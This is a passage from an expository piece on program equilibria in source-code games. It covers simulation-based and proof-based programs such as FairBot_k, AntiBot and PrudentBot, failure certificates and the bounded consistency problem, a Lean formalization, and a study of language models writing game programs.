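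Another advantage of simulation, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), is that a program can run its opponent without understanding the opponent's code. This helps when the opponent is something like a large neural network, about which it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything.

They also extend the method to more than two players. With three players, each run that doesn't stop at once starts two more, so if ε is below 1/2, the number of runs tends to grow and may never stop growing. Their version fixes the depth of simulation in advance. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs on copies of the sequence with one or more numbers removed from the start, so each simulated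 program gets a smaller count.

These programs halt with probability 1, but for small ε their expected running time is infinite because they repeat the same simulations on every branch. If a program stores and reuses each result, its expected running time becomes finite and grows polynomially with 1/ε.

If all the players' programs read the same random sequence, they can sustain any payoffs that the game allows, provided that each player gets more than the others could force them down to. Without a shared sequence, Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs can't sustain everything that Tennenholtz's text comparison can. A cheating program can use a single random number to determine whether it defects in all of its simulated runs. When those runs cooperate, the other programs detect no defection to punish, and their own random draws are independent of the cheating program's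 real move. In one three-player example, a player who cheats this way with a defection probability of 3/4 gets at least 10.6 on average, instead of the 10 from full cooperation.

Players don't have to agree beforehand on whether to use simulation or proof. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the grounded program and the unlimited FairBot cooperate. Let G be the statement that the grounded program cooperates with FairBot. If G has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the grounded program, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. The proof system can therefore prove □G → G, and G follows by Löb's theorem.

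Both implications also hold for FairBot_k, so the bounded Löb theorem should give the same result for large k. But the grounded program usually has to run FairBot_k, including its proof search, to copy its move, and the match then takes at least as long as the search.

### Starting with a known proof

The theorem holds for any search order, so a program can try the known proof of cooperation first. Critch and colleagues reply that this can make proof-based programs faster than simulation-based ones. How much this helps depends on how much the two designers must agree on beforehand.

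A program can store the proof as a template with gaps for the two programs' source code, and fill them in once it has read its opponent's. It can't simply store the proof as a fixed text, because the proof mentions the program's own source code, which would then have to contain the proof.

Most of the template is the same for every pair of programs, because it follows the steps of the bounded Löb theorem. The part that depends on the code is the proof that both programs cooperate if a short enough proof of their cooperation exists. A designer can write this part once for two identical copies. If the other designer has rewritten the search loop, somebody has to prove that the new loop still covers every string of up to k characters. A template that fits only one exact text would work in the same cases as Tennenholtz's text comparison, and the program would have to fall back on the slow search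 for any other opponent.

Designers could allow more variation by attaching to each program a proof that it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. The opponent would check the attached proof and add the common steps. Designers would have to agree on a proof system and on where to attach the proof, but could write their programs independently. Critch and colleagues expect this kind of trade-off between freedom of implementation and speed of verification.

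The exhaustive search has to stay in the code even if it never runs, because the proof of cooperation relies on FairBot_k being able to find any proof of at most k characters. A program that tried only the template would not have this property. Neither would a program that defects when its time runs out, so its designer would need a new argument that the search reaches a suitable proof in time.

Search order also doesn't help against a defector, because no proof of cooperation exists and FairBot_k has to go through every string before it defects. The organiser could set a deadline and count a missing answer as defection, but then someone could write an opponent that provably returns C, but only after the deadline. FairBot_k might find the proof quickly and cooperate, while the organiser recorded the opponent as defecting. To prevent this, the statement that FairBot_k tries to prove would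 have to include the deadline.

### Open Problem 4 and the Lean formalization

In Open Problem 4, Critch and colleagues ask for an implementation of FairBot_k that uses the guided proof search of an existing proof assistant, such as HOL or Coq, to see whether two copies halt and cooperate on an ordinary computer. They conjecture that this is possible and ask how much the two implementations could then differ. As of September 2026, the smaller experiment that Levine proposes for a weak system had also not been done.

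Barasz and colleagues have a working algorithm for their unlimited programs, written in Haskell and fast enough for tournaments between dozens of them. It uses provability logic to calculate what each program would do, so the programs themselves never search for proofs. Critch and colleagues pose the further problem of making the algorithm also report how long each proof has to be.

Duclaux and colleagues also study the programs from outside, in a Lean formalization of about 159,000 lines and around 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The work took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and the overall structure, and AI agents wrote most of the code. Lean checks every step, so a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. To know what the theorems mean, a reader has to trust only ten definitions and an existing logic library.

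Duclaux and colleagues prove how the programs behave but do not run them, because they consider the search computationally impractical. They also do not write out a proof that a program could try first, as Critch and colleagues suggest. For two copies of FairBot_k, they again use Gödel's completeness theorem, which shows that a proof of □_k p(k) → p(k) exists without writing it down. A designer following the suggestion would still have to write out that proof.

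Language models can already write programs for source-code games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had a model, Kimi-K2, write Python programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid. Each match had ten rounds of submissions, and before each new submission the model could read its opponent's previous program. The programs inspected their opponent's code much more in the first round of submissions than in later ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they moved towards simple rules based on past play, such as copying the opponent's last move. One program in the coin game simulated its opponent's reply before choosing a move.

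Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used no formal verification and reported no program that searches for proofs. This is weak evidence against proof search in a one-shot game, because each of their programs played ten moves and could punish defection along the way. They also tested whether language models can read a program and predict whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best result was 88%, for o4-mini, on 239 programs with their telling names removed. A program that acted on such predictions would not need to search for proofs, but it would sometimes cooperate with a defector.

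### When a program needs proof that a search failed

Increasing k settles the match between two copies of FairBot_k, but it would not settle every match, even with unlimited computing time. Some matches require a failure certificate, which is a proof that a search for some other proof, up to a given length, fails.

If a search through all strings of up to k characters fails, the system can always prove that it failed, for example by going through the strings one at a time. But that proof is far longer than k characters. Duclaux and colleagues show, with a program they call AntiBot, that a certificate of at most k characters can't always exist:

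```
AntiBot_k(opponent):
    search for a proof of at most k characters
        that AntiBot_k(AntiBot_k) = D
    if there is one, return C
    otherwise return D
```

Suppose AntiBot_k plays its own copy and the search succeeds. Then both cooperate, so the system has proved a false statement, that the copy defects, which a sound system can't do. The search therefore fails and AntiBot_k defects, as does its copy. The statement it was trying to prove is true, but has no proof of at most k characters.

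Suppose every failed search had a certificate short enough to fit within k characters along with the few lines that derive the program's default action. For AntiBot_k, the certificate and those lines would form a proof that it defects against its copy. AntiBot_k would find this proof and cooperate, which contradicts the previous paragraph. So AntiBot_k's failed search has no certificate that short, however large k is.

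AntiBot_k is an artificial case, but ordinary failure certificates are also long, because they imply that the system has no proof of a contradiction somewhat shorter than k characters. If it had one, any short statement would follow in a few more lines, and the search would succeed.

Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the system can't prove Con(n) for all n at once, so it has to prove it separately for each n. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of these proofs is at least n^c for some fixed c > 0. The length of a proof that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy, by contrast, grows only with log k.

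A match that needs a certificate depends on whether Con(n) has a proof of about n characters. Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem and know of no answer. Even showing that the shortest proof's length grows in proportion to n might not be enough, because a proof of 0.5n characters could fit within the limit but one of 2n characters could not. A constant factor of this size might depend on the notation, which in self-play only changes the threshold k̂.

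Duclaux and colleagues examined the 78 matches between twelve programs, including each program against itself. They settled 69, and for the other nine they gave alternative outcomes that depend on whether a certificate fits. One of the nine is FairBot_k against a program that cooperates with everybody except CupodBot. To recognise CupodBot, this program searches for a proof that its opponent's text is CupodBot's. Against FairBot_k, that search fails and the program cooperates, whatever k is. But FairBot_k can verify that the program cooperates only with a proof that the search fails. If that proof fits, both cooperate. If it doesn't, FairBot_k defects and gets 3. The opponent's designer could avoid the problem by comparing the two texts directly, because the result of a comparison has a short proof.

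### PrudentBot

The problem is harder to avoid for PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to improve on FairBot. Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot cooperates and gets 2, although it could safely defect and get 3. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. Critch and colleagues add that in a population of programs, PrudentBots could drive out the unconditional cooperators that defectors exploit.

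In 2022 they listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. They were unsure whether known results in logic were enough to produce bounded versions of all the programs that Barasz and colleagues had described.

Duclaux and colleagues define a PrudentBot_k that searches for both proofs in one system, with a limit of k characters for each. When it plays FairBot_k, it must prove that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot. FairBot_k does so because no proof of DefectBot's cooperation exists, so PrudentBot_k has to prove that FairBot_k's search fails. If that proof fits within k characters, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, PrudentBot_k defects, and so does FairBot_k, which never cooperates with a defector. Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k one of these two outcomes must occur, and that mutual cooperation would imply a proof of Con(n) of about n characters, for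 n slightly below k. The same two outcomes remain open when PrudentBot_k plays a copy of itself.

Barasz and colleagues faced a version of this problem with no limit on proof length. Peano Arithmetic can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because it would then also prove its own consistency. They therefore had PrudentBot use a stronger system, PA+1, to test whether its opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

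Duclaux and colleagues write that with limited proofs "there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget". This holds for their programs, which all use the same system, but the solution of Barasz and colleagues seems to work for limited proofs too. PA+1 can prove in one step that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot for all k, because a proof of DefectBot's cooperation would contradict the added axiom. The length of this proof for a particular k grows only with log k, so it fits within the budget once k is large enough.

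Peano Arithmetic can verify that PA+1 has this proof, so FairBot_k can rely on passing PrudentBot_k's DefectBot test. If a short enough proof of mutual cooperation exists, both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate. The bounded Löb theorem then gives mutual cooperation for large k. This result depends on PrudentBot_k using a stronger system than its opponent. If FairBot_k also searched for its proofs in PA+1, a certificate that its search failed would imply that PA+1 is consistent, and PrudentBot_k would need a still stronger system.
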